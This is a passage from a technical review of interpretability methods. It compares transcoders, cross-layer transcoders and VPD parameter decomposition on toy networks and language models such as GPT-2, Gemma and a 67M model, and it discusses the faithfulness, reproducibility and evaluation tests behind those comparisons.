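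For example, with $\lambda = 1$ and $b = 2$, the latent has an activation of 1 on $p$ and correctly returns 1 for all three entries. If the first entry drops to 0.9, the activation also drops to 0.9. If the other latents stay inactive, all three outputs then fall to 0.9, although only the first should.

Olah's proposed remedy uses this difference. The Jacobian $J$ of a layer is the matrix that records how much each output changes when one input changes slightly. For the first three entries at $p$, the network's Jacobian is the identity matrix, while the memorised latent's is a matrix of ones. Jacobian matching adds a penalty on the difference:

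$$\lVert J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}}\rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}_v\,\lVert J_{\text{MLP}}\,v - J_{\text{TC}}\,v\rVert^2$$

The left side is the sum of the squared differences between the entries, which is 6 in this example. Calculating it directly would take too much compute for a large layer, but the right side requires only random vectors $v$ with independent entries of mean 0 and variance 1.

In the toy model, this penalty removed the memorised latent, although the latents for the first three entries remained slightly off. Olah also warns that a transcoder could match the right slopes with latents that have large weights but are barely active, and that an exact match may be undesirable under superposition. If a network spreads one feature over ten neurons, the Jacobian contains one strong direction for that feature and nine weak ones for other things the neurons help to represent. Olah calls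 the note preliminary and asks readers to have low confidence in its claims.

Neither Olah nor Bushnaq and colleagues consider what parameter decomposition would do with $p$, but we can work it out for the matrix that reads the inputs. Take four kinds of input: each of the first three entries alone, and $p$. A rank-one part reads a single direction and has no threshold, so it can be exactly inactive on at most two of the four, and no part can be active only on $p$. The matrix can be split so that only one part is active on $p$, but this split needs five active parts instead of three across the other three inputs. If those three inputs are equally common, the split lowers the importance penalty only when $p$ is more common than each of them. So parameter decomposition can also learn the wrong parts here, but the repeated input has to be much more common than for a transcoder, which can give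 $p$ a latent of its own.

### A skipped layer

Cross-layer transcoders can fail in another way, which a forum post, *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits*, demonstrates on a network with hand-written weights. The network takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ also differs from $d$. In the first layer, four neurons detect the possible differences, for example $e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1)$. In the second layer, one neuron combines their outputs:

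$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

Both differences are needed to make $i$ positive. The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and with enough pressure for sparsity it reproduced both layers perfectly without using any latents in the second. Eight latents in the first layer formed a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the four input combinations for which the answer is "true" and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. A circuit drawn from this transcoder would show the computation as a single step, although the network does it in two.

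The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because an active latent can write to additional layers for little or no extra penalty. Suppose a latent writes a vector of length 1 to each of two layers. The usual penalty depends on the length of the two vectors concatenated, which is √2, or about 1.41. If two separate latents wrote these vectors, the total would be 2. If the penalty counts active latents instead, writing to the second layer adds nothing to it.

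The same researchers looked for signs of this in language models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoders often had more than three times as many active latents in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer transcoder's contribution to the predicted token came from the first two layers. These results fit the explanation, but the forum post calls them indirect evidence because nobody knows the true circuits. One commenter suggested feeding the toy transcoder inputs other than +1 and −1 to test whether the shortcut also leads to wrong predictions.

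### Interpretable latents in language models

Early research on language models focused on whether people could understand the latents. In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) trained transcoders on models with 120 million, 410 million and 1.4 billion parameters. They reported that transcoders did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, faithfulness and interpretability. They also used transcoders to trace circuits through MLP layers, including the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to compare numbers.

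Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, made a broader comparison. They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a linear map from the layer's input straight to its output:

$$f(x) = W_2\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_1x+b_1) + W_{\text{skip}}\,x + b_2$$

TopK keeps the $k$ most active latents and sets the rest to zero. To score a latent, they had one language model write an explanation of it from example texts and then tested whether a language model could use the explanation. In the detection test, it decides which texts activate the latent. In the fuzzing test, it judges whether the highlighted words are the ones that do. The table gives the fuzzing scores and the percentage by which the model's loss rises when the replacement is inserted:

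| Model | $k$ | Fuzzing, autoencoder | Fuzzing, transcoder | Fuzzing, skip | Loss rise, autoencoder | Loss rise, transcoder | Loss rise, skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32 | 74.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 | 1.10 | 1.23 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 160M | 64 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 86.9 | 0.79 | 1.46 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 410M | 32 | 78.4 | – | 89.5 | 0.49 | – | 0.43 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32 | 77.2 | – | 85.7 | 1.50 | – | 1.00 |
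| Gemma 2 2B | 32 | 80.5 | – | 84.6 | 1.60 | – | 0.53 |

Transcoders were easier to explain than sparse autoencoders in every comparison, and detection scores followed the same pattern. But in both settings that included a plain transcoder, the transcoder raised the loss more than the autoencoder did. The improvement in loss came from the skip connection, which isn't sparse and which Paulo and colleagues didn't try to interpret. They also found about as much absorption in transcoders as in sparse autoencoders, although those measurements were noisy.

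These tests can't detect the failures seen in the toy models. The memorised latent would be very easy to explain because it responds to exactly one input, and it would also reduce reconstruction error on the training data.

### Neurons in disguise

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) reports a more direct test, which compares the latents with the layer they imitate. It covers 13 published transcoders on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Shabalin also worked on the 2025 comparison.

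The MLP layers of these models have gated neurons, which multiply two readings of the input $x$:

$$a_i = \sigma\bigl(W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}x\bigr)\,\bigl(W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}x\bigr)$$

where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function. When such a neuron is strongly active, it responds mainly to one direction, which is $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}+W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ for positive activations and $W_{\text{up}}^{(i)}-W_{\text{gate}}^{(i)}$ for negative ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore treated each neuron as two units. They called a latent a neuron feature if its reading and writing directions both had a cosine similarity of more than 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. The cut-off isn't arbitrary, because in most of the transcoders these latents form a visibly separate cluster.

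In late layers, neuron features typically account for more than half of all latent activations, although they are a much smaller share of the dictionary. Across the Gemma transcoders, their share of the dictionary in late layers rises from 5.9 per cent for the smallest model to 37.1 per cent for the largest, and their share of activations rises from 57.9 to 82.8 per cent. Neuron features are rare in early layers. Their share also depends on the transcoder's training. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained their own transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, and neuron features made up only 13 to 25 per cent of activations in these.

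For their most important result, they compared the transcoder's Jacobian with the layer's, the same measure Olah's remedy uses, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. In one late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the whole transcoder scored about 0.3. The neuron features, which are latents that copy the layer's own neurons, scored the same on their own, while all the other latents together scored about 0.05. So nearly all of the agreement came from the neuron features.

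The other latents were also less reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. In a pair with about a million latents each, only about 22,000 latents in one transcoder had a close match in the other. Almost half of these matched latents were neuron features, and in the smallest pair the share was 78 per cent. They also tried starting each latent near a neuron's direction. Training reached the same loss faster, and 92 per cent of latents ended up with a reading direction similar to a neuron's (a cosine above 0.5), compared with 11 per cent after a random start. Transcoders with very different latents can therefore have nearly the same loss.

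The remaining latents can still be useful. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that transcoders had latents for three quarters of the specific two-word phrases they tested, while the neurons had almost none, but they are unsure whether the original model represents such phrases as separate units. Their general measure of faithfulness covers only how the layer responds to small changes, not the effect of removing a latent. They did remove latents in a case study of addition in Llama 3.1 8B, where deleting the contributions of the relevant neuron features lowered accuracy from 94.3 to 30.6 per cent. In two cross-layer transcoders, latents that wrote more to later layers resembled neurons less. This fits the skipped-layer problem, but they call the result preliminary.

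### Replacing all four MLP layers

Bushnaq and colleagues compared VPD with per-layer and cross-layer transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers of the 67M model at once and measuring the rise in loss. The transcoders used BatchTopK, which fixes the average number of active latents per token across a batch but lets the number vary between tokens. The same team developed VPD and chose the transcoders' settings, so an independent repetition would be valuable.

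It isn't obvious how to count active parts fairly. A VPD subcomponent belongs to one matrix, and each MLP layer has two. A per-layer latent stands for part of a whole layer, and a cross-layer latent can write to several. The researchers therefore counted in three ways: active units per module (a matrix for VPD, a layer for transcoders), active units that help produce one MLP layer's output, and the total number of parameters in active units. The example below assumes ten active units in every module and uses the dimensions of the 67M model, leaving out biases:

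| Method | Per module | Per MLP output | Active parameters, all four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder | 10 | 10 | 61,440 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 10 | 10 to 40 | 107,520 |
| VPD | 10 | 20 | 307,200 |

VPD has five times as many parameters as the per-layer transcoder because it has twice as many modules and its subcomponents connect 768 activations to 3,072 neurons. At the same sparsity, VPD raised the loss less than either kind of transcoder under every counting method the researchers used.

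None of the counts includes the network that predicts VPD's importances. A transcoder selects its active latents with a single matrix and a threshold, and an ordinary transcoder uses only the layer's own input. VPD's predictor is larger than the language model and takes input from every layer and position, so some of VPD's advantage could come from better selection instead of better parts. The comparison also lacks a baseline that uses the model's own most active neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, with one linear map trained to correct the output, such neurons preserved the model's predictions better than transcoders did, although they reconstructed the layer's activations less accurately.

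### The same training objective

Bushnaq and colleagues point out that their first comparison was unfair in a more basic way. They had trained VPD to preserve the model's final output, but had trained the transcoders to reproduce each layer's activations, including details that may not affect the output. They therefore trained new transcoders end to end, with the KL divergence from the original model's output as the loss.

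This requires another choice. If one replaces several layers, each transcoder can receive either the original model's activations (clean input) or activations that already contain the errors of earlier transcoders (error propagation). One can also replace a single layer at a time. A transcoder that computed exactly what its layer computes would do equally well with clean input and with error propagation. The table gives the rise in loss, in nats, when the researchers tested each method in the way they had trained it and in another way:

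| Method and training | Tested as trained | Tested another way |
|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders, clean input | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Per-layer transcoders, error propagation | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Per-layer transcoders, one layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |
| VPD | 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.32 to 0.42 |

VPD's lead disappears when the transcoders have the same objective and the test matches their training. With 16 active latents per layer, for example, transcoders trained on clean input raised the loss by about 0.23, compared with 0.42 for VPD. But they failed badly when their inputs contained errors. Cross-layer transcoders showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders had learned to compensate for one another's errors instead of approximating their own layers, and that VPD's somewhat higher loss results from its faithfulness.

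The failures are strong evidence against the end-to-end transcoders, but VPD's stability is weaker evidence in its favour. VPD's training masks a different random selection of matrices at every step, so, as the researchers acknowledge, it covers situations like all three tests. Each transcoder was trained on only one such situation. Training transcoders with a random selection of layers replaced at each step would show how much of VPD's stability comes from its training and how much from its use of the original weights.

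Despite its stability, VPD still raised the loss by at least 0.32 when it replaced one MLP layer at a time, about twice as much as the transcoders trained for that test did. This is more than the earlier results for the whole model would suggest, where keeping only subcomponents with an importance above 0 in all 24 matrices raised the loss by 0.23. Replacing only the MLP matrices should raise it less, so the two tests probably differed in some other way as well.

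### The intruder test

A decomposition could preserve the output well and still consist of parts that nobody can understand. To compare interpretability, Bushnaq and colleagues used intruder detection. A language model receives several texts that activate a given latent or subcomponent, plus one that doesn't, and has to pick out the intruder. If the unit responds to one recognisable thing, such as the start of an emoticon, the intruder should be easy to spot. Random guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time.

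A VPD subcomponent counted as active if its causal importance exceeded a cut-off, and the results depended strongly on that cut-off. With a cut-off of 0.1, VPD's scores improved greatly and became competitive with those of both kinds of transcoder trained layer by layer, which is the standard method. VPD also scored higher than the transcoders trained end to end.

They justify the cut-off by noting that raising it from 0 to 0.1 hardly changes the loss. This is reasonable, and BatchTopK already removes a transcoder's weaker activations. But restricting a test to strong activations can make other units look more coherent too. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder latents when they used only the strongest activations, but clearly harder when they sampled the full range. VPD's score is therefore best read as applying to subcomponents that matter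 appreciably, not to every subcomponent the predictor marks as slightly important.

Training transcoders end to end helped them preserve the model's output better but made their latents less coherent. VPD also trains on the output, yet its subcomponents were about as coherent as the latents of transcoders trained layer by layer. This combination is a more convincing advantage than VPD's lead in the first comparison, which depended on the difference in objectives. In their forum announcement, Bushnaq and colleagues say only that VPD compares "somewhat favourably" with transcoders.

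### What carries over

Transcoders' failures on toy models have predicted their behavior on language models better than their success has. In Olah's network without the repeated input, the correct latents are the network's own neurons, so recovering them doesn't show that a transcoder can find a computation spread over several neurons. In language models, the latents that copy neurons also have the best evidence of faithfulness. There is little evidence from either setting that the other latents are faithful, though they are the main reason to use a transcoder. The skipped layer probably carries over as well, since the penalty that causes it is the same in both settings and cross-layer transcoders on language models rely heavily on early layers.

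For parameter decomposition, the comparison supports a modest form of transfer. One set of VPD subcomponents works under several kinds of replacement, and many of them respond to recognisable things. We would expect this if the constraints that worked in toy models also kept VPD close to the language model's own computation. But the transcoders' failures don't show that VPD found the right parts, and the comparison doesn't test whether a subcomponent blends correlated features or has absorbed a more general feature.

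## Checking a decomposition when the true mechanisms are unknown

The true mechanisms of the 67M model are unknown, so researchers have to check its decompositions indirectly. They have measured reconstruction, resistance to ablation and success at spotting intruders. They have also compared training runs, traced single predictions and edited the model by hand. The third premise of the argument for transfer holds only if a wrong decomposition would fail at least one of these tests.

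### Agreement between training runs

A method that finds real mechanisms should find the same ones from different random starting points. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD five times on the 67M model, changing only the random seed. They compared the runs using the direction score from the toy models (the average cosine similarity of the best matches), with a second run in place of the true mechanisms.

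| What they compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| VPD, reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents | 0.28 |
| VPD, whole subcomponents before training | 0.01 |
| VPD, groups of subcomponents | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders, trained layer by layer | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.44 |
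| Cross-layer transcoders, trained end to end | 0.35 |

The similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions, so a score of 0.28 would result if both directions were off by about 58°. This score is far above the one before training but far below the one for the toy model of superposition, where SPD found the same columns from every starting point. Because 0.28 is an average, every subcomponent might recur roughly, or about a quarter might recur almost exactly while the rest don't recur at all. In the second case, researchers could keep the quarter that recurs.

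Two runs can disagree without either being wrong. In the toy model with the added identity matrix, any two independent directions in the plane work equally well as a pair of subcomponents. Only their sum is fixed, so comparing groups of subcomponents instead of single ones should remove this kind of disagreement. In the 67M model, groups agree only slightly better across runs than single subcomponents do, although the researchers had not tuned the grouping carefully.

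Agreement between runs also doesn't guarantee that the parts are right. Transcoders trained layer by layer have the highest scores in the table, yet nothing in their training makes them compute a layer's output the way the layer does. Their agreement may also depend on their size, which was only about 4,000 latents here. In Shabalin and Piotrowski's transcoders on a larger model, about 30 per cent of latents had a close match in a second run when the transcoder had 32,000 latents, but only 2 per cent did when it had a million. Comparing runs can expose results that depend on chance, but not errors that the training objective rewards, such as Olah's memorised input or a blend of correlated features.

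### Tracing one prediction

After "The princess lost", the 67M model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out how, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the subcomponents and learned new importances for this prediction alone, keeping as few subcomponents as possible while the masked model still predicted "her". They did this once with random and adversarial masks, and once using only the importances themselves as masks. The last three columns give the probability of "her" under each kind of mask:

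| Masks used to find the circuit | Subcomponents | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| Importances only | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

Four of the six subcomponents in the circuit carry the information that a princess is female from "princess" to "lost", through the first MLP layer and the last attention layer. The other two, in the third MLP layer, respond to the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The same six also produce "her" when "lady" replaces "princess". It takes the adversarial test to show that this account is incomplete. The prediction fails when the search chooses which of the supposedly unimportant subcomponents to restore, so the model must be using many more of them.

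The larger circuit contains almost the same two pathways, which contribute most to the prediction. Removing one subcomponent of the first pathway from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". This is good evidence because it comes from the original model, not a masked version. The researchers also traced "The prince lost his crown". Of the 150 subcomponents in the first circuit, 95 reappeared at the same positions. The ones that carry "female" did not, which is what we would expect if the explanation is right.

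Most of the 150 subcomponents remain unexplained, however, and one of those that carry "female" also responds in unrelated contexts, perhaps scientific ones. The procedure rewards a high probability for "her" rather than a match to the model's own probability of 0.586, so the circuit may omit whatever makes the model less certain. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that nobody could compute the model's output from the circuit's attributions alone, so the attributions don't yet explain the algorithm.

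In their second example, the model predicts the closing angle bracket after "< u , v". The earlier ablations showed that removing the second layer's relevant attention outputs from the intact model almost eliminates this prediction. Removing them from the traced circuit of 158 subcomponents lowers the bracket's probability to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but leaves it at almost 1 when the importances serve as masks. Someone who used only this weaker test would wrongly conclude that the layer doesn't matter. Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the same problem affects a large part of the published work on finding circuits.

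The bracket circuit also suggested a new prediction. Its attention queries didn't seem to depend on the comma, so the researchers checked whether the model would close the bracket straight after "u". The model did favour the bracket there, but with a probability of only 0.119. Researchers can test predictions like this on the original model without knowing its true mechanisms, but a correct prediction supports one decomposition over another only if the other doesn't make it too.

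### Editing the model by hand

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change one behaviour. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the 67M model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, such as ":o". They chose one of the six emoticon subcomponents in the third layer's MLP output matrix and replaced its writing direction:

$$W' = W - \Bigl(\vec{U} + \alpha\,\frac{\vec{u}_o}{\lVert \vec{u}_o\rVert}\Bigr)\vec{V}^\top$$

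Here $\vec{u}_o$ is the direction that raises the probability of "o", and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. The subcomponent's inner activation is negative on emoticons, so the minus sign makes "o" more likely.

Bushnaq and colleagues compared the hand edit with LoRA adapters, which add a trained low-rank matrix to the original weights. They trained the adapters to predict "o" after the start of an emoticon while changing other predictions as little as possible. They then measured side effects on the 20 tokens either side of an emoticon and on text in general. Adapters trained on 947 examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit on both measures. Those trained on only ten examples had smaller side effects than the hand edit near emoticons, but larger ones on text in general. The researchers call the investigation very preliminary and the example "cherry picked", because they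 deliberately chose a behaviour that seemed to have a few subcomponents dedicated to it.

An edit like this would reveal whether the subcomponent also did unrelated work, because changing it would then disturb other text. But the edit is weak evidence about whether the subcomponent is a complete mechanism. It discards the original writing direction, so it mainly tests whether the reading direction detects emoticons. A direction from a simple classifier trained on labelled emoticons might have worked as well, but the researchers didn't include one in the comparison. They measured success only where the chosen subcomponent was active, so any emoticons it missed didn't count against the edit. They also used the subcomponent to select the adapters' training examples, so the adapters depended on the decomposition for their labels.

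### A language model with known parts

Another approach is to train a language model whose parts are easier to identify. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, describe a five-layer model trained on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories. Each MLP layer has 8,192 neurons but uses only the eight most active at each position:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\,x)\bigr) = \sum_{i\in S(x)} a_i(x)\,v_i$$

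where $S(x)$ is the set of active neurons, $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $v_i$ is its column of $V_{\text{out}}$. By construction, then, the output is a sum of at most eight known vectors. That doesn't guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning, so Korznikov and colleagues tested this separately. A language model described what activates a neuron, then used the description to pick out new texts that activate it. It was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for an ordinary model with the same loss and 50 per cent for guessing.

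They then trained a sparse autoencoder and a transcoder on the middle layer, giving both the correct number of latents and the correct number of active ones:

| Method | Normalised squared error | Average similarity to the true vectors $v_i$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.038 | 0.465 |
| Transcoder | 0.010 | 0.709 |

The transcoder's error is 3.8 times lower and its similarity 52.6 per cent higher. It has the same form as the layer, which could have given it an unfair advantage, but it still did better when Korznikov and colleagues changed the number of active latents or how they were selected. They attribute its better results to being trained to imitate the layer's computation.

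For the third premise, the gap between the two columns matters more than which method scored better. The transcoder could have copied the layer exactly, and it reproduces the output almost perfectly. Yet its average similarity of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of about 45° from the true vectors. Rare neurons may explain part of the gap, since they barely affect the error but count as much as common ones in the similarity score. The error alone would not have revealed that so many vectors were wrong.

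Korznikov and colleagues didn't test parameter decomposition, but the architecture suggests that the correct decomposition would give each neuron one rank-one subcomponent in each matrix, because each neuron has one row of $V_{\text{in}}$ and one column of $V_{\text{out}}$. Weakening an idle neuron can't bring it into the top eight, so ablating any combination of idle neurons leaves the output unchanged. The correct decomposition would therefore survive any adversarial search. Applying VPD to this model would show whether the method finds the neurons or blends those that tend to be active together in real text, which no published test of VPD has measured.

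### Describing single weights

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied models that are sparse in a different way, with about 98 or 99 per cent of their weights forced to zero. They asked how many of the remaining weights have a short description of when they matter. They set each of these weights to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules, as short programs, for where the weight matters.

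To score a rule $f$, they removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If $L_0$ is the original loss, $L_\varnothing$ the loss without the weight and $L_f$ the loss with the weight kept only where $f$ applies, then

$$\text{recovery}(f) = 1 - \frac{L_f - L_0}{L_\varnothing - L_0}$$

They repeated this with the weight kept only where the rule does not apply, and called the result the inverse. Suppose that removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If keeping it only where the rule applies reduces the rise to 2, recovery is 0.8. If keeping it only where the rule does not apply reduces the rise to 9, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of recovery and one minus the inverse, so here it is 0.8. A weight passes if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of all positions.

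| Model | Passes on the text used to write the rule | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on SimpleStories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on SimpleStories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only non-zero weights. In Pythia-70m, about one weight in eight seemed to have a description, but almost none passed the strictest test. With 100 attempts per weight, some rules fit the original text by chance. The sparse models did much better, especially on weights with a large effect on the loss, where about a quarter passed reliably. Still, most of their non-zero weights have no reliable short description. A description of when a weight matters also doesn't explain what the weight does.

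Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim hope to use the same method on ordinary models once researchers find a better way to divide up those models' parameters. VPD's subcomponents are an obvious candidate. The test would be more demanding than spotting an intruder, because a description would have to predict where removing the subcomponent does harm.

### Whether a sparse model can stand in for an ordinary one

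Sparse language models have much of what toy models lack, including real text as input and attention layers. A method that failed on them would be hard to trust on ordinary language models.

Success would be weaker evidence, because training forces these models to have the property that decomposition methods look for. In the *Sparse Transformer*, inactive neurons contribute nothing to the output, whereas the inactive parts of an ordinary model interfere with it slightly. The two SimpleStories models in the table have the same architecture, but reliable descriptions are about six times as common in the sparse one. The toy model of superposition does have interference, but all its features are independent. The sparse language models have realistic features but far less interference. A method could therefore pass both tests and still fail on a model that combines realistic features with more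 interference.

An experiment by Korznikov and colleagues suggests a way to check a decomposition method. They trained an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192. Each neuron in the smaller layer served many purposes, with about 150 of the original neurons accounting for 80 per cent of its activity. Researchers could decompose the smaller layer and check whether the parts match the original neurons. A match or mismatch wouldn't be conclusive, because the smaller layer learned only to produce similar outputs and may compute them differently. The imitation is also imperfect, with a normalised error of 0.078.

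### Grouping subcomponents

Even a correct set of subcomponents still needs the right grouping. VPD's grouping method minimises the cost of describing which groups the model uses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{group}} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,\bigl(\log_2 k + \alpha\,r_i\bigr)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is the number of positions at which group $i$ matters, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in it. The method keeps merging groups, usually choosing one of the cheapest merges, until only one is left. It then goes back to the point where merging stopped lowering the cost. In the bracket circuit, one of the resulting groups links a subcomponent in the second attention layer with two in the third, all of which matter mainly on opening angle brackets. This looks like a sensible group, but no known answer exists to compare it with.

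Mayner's *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, an undated and unreviewed note on Goodfire's website, tests rules for grouping subcomponents, first on toy networks with known answers and then on the 67M model. It compares ten measures of which subcomponents belong together. The toy tests use 20 decompositions of networks with one to three MLP layers, and a score on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Grouping subcomponents that are important at the same time scored 0.99. A measure based on the subcomponents' effects on the output, which Mayner had expected to do better, scored −0.01.

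The near-perfect result used continuous importances and the correct number of groups, which nobody knows for a language model. When Mayner treated importance as on or off with a cut-off of 0.01, the default in VPD's grouping method, the score fell to 0.76. The ranking of methods also depends on the test. On another set of artificial decompositions, grouping by simultaneous importance did no better than chance, while the output-based measure scored 0.36.

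The 67M model has no known correct groups to compare with, so Mayner measured how well the model preserves its predictions when only some groups remain. Grouping by simultaneous importance did best again, but this test favours it, because keeping together the parts that the model needs at the same moment helps preserve its output. Mayner also removed groups chosen for a particular prediction, such as "her" after "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to". Removing groups based on simultaneous importance lowered the log-probability of "her" by 14.2 nats, compared with less than 2 for either of the two main alternatives. Across the tests, however, removing these groups also harmed predictions on unrelated text more, so some of their larger effect may not be specific to the chosen prediction.

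The toy test measures whether the groups are correct, but the test on the 67M model measures only whether they are useful. The note also needs independent checking because it expands VPD as "variational" parameter decomposition, and its score for the VPD toy networks excludes their output matrices, which failed a quality check.

### Whether there is a single right answer

All these tests assume that networks larger than toy models have true mechanisms to find. Bushnaq and colleagues leave that question open in their footnote. When discussing the disagreement between training runs, they suggest that a network may have a whole space of equally good decompositions instead of one correct set of parts. They therefore give more weight to whether a decomposition is faithful to the model's computation than to whether it recurs across runs.

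There are many equally good ways to divide the toy model's identity matrix. If language models contain many blocks like it, researchers should compare different decompositions' predictions about ablations, edits and new inputs rather than the directions of their parts.

But one could use the same argument to excuse a method that hasn't found the right answer. We would expect low agreement if many decompositions are equally good, but also if training stops at a different flawed one each time. Researchers could distinguish these cases by improving the training and measuring agreement again. If agreement rises as the decompositions become more robust, much of the present disagreement is probably error. If very robust decompositions still differ, the idea of a single set of true mechanisms becomes harder to defend.
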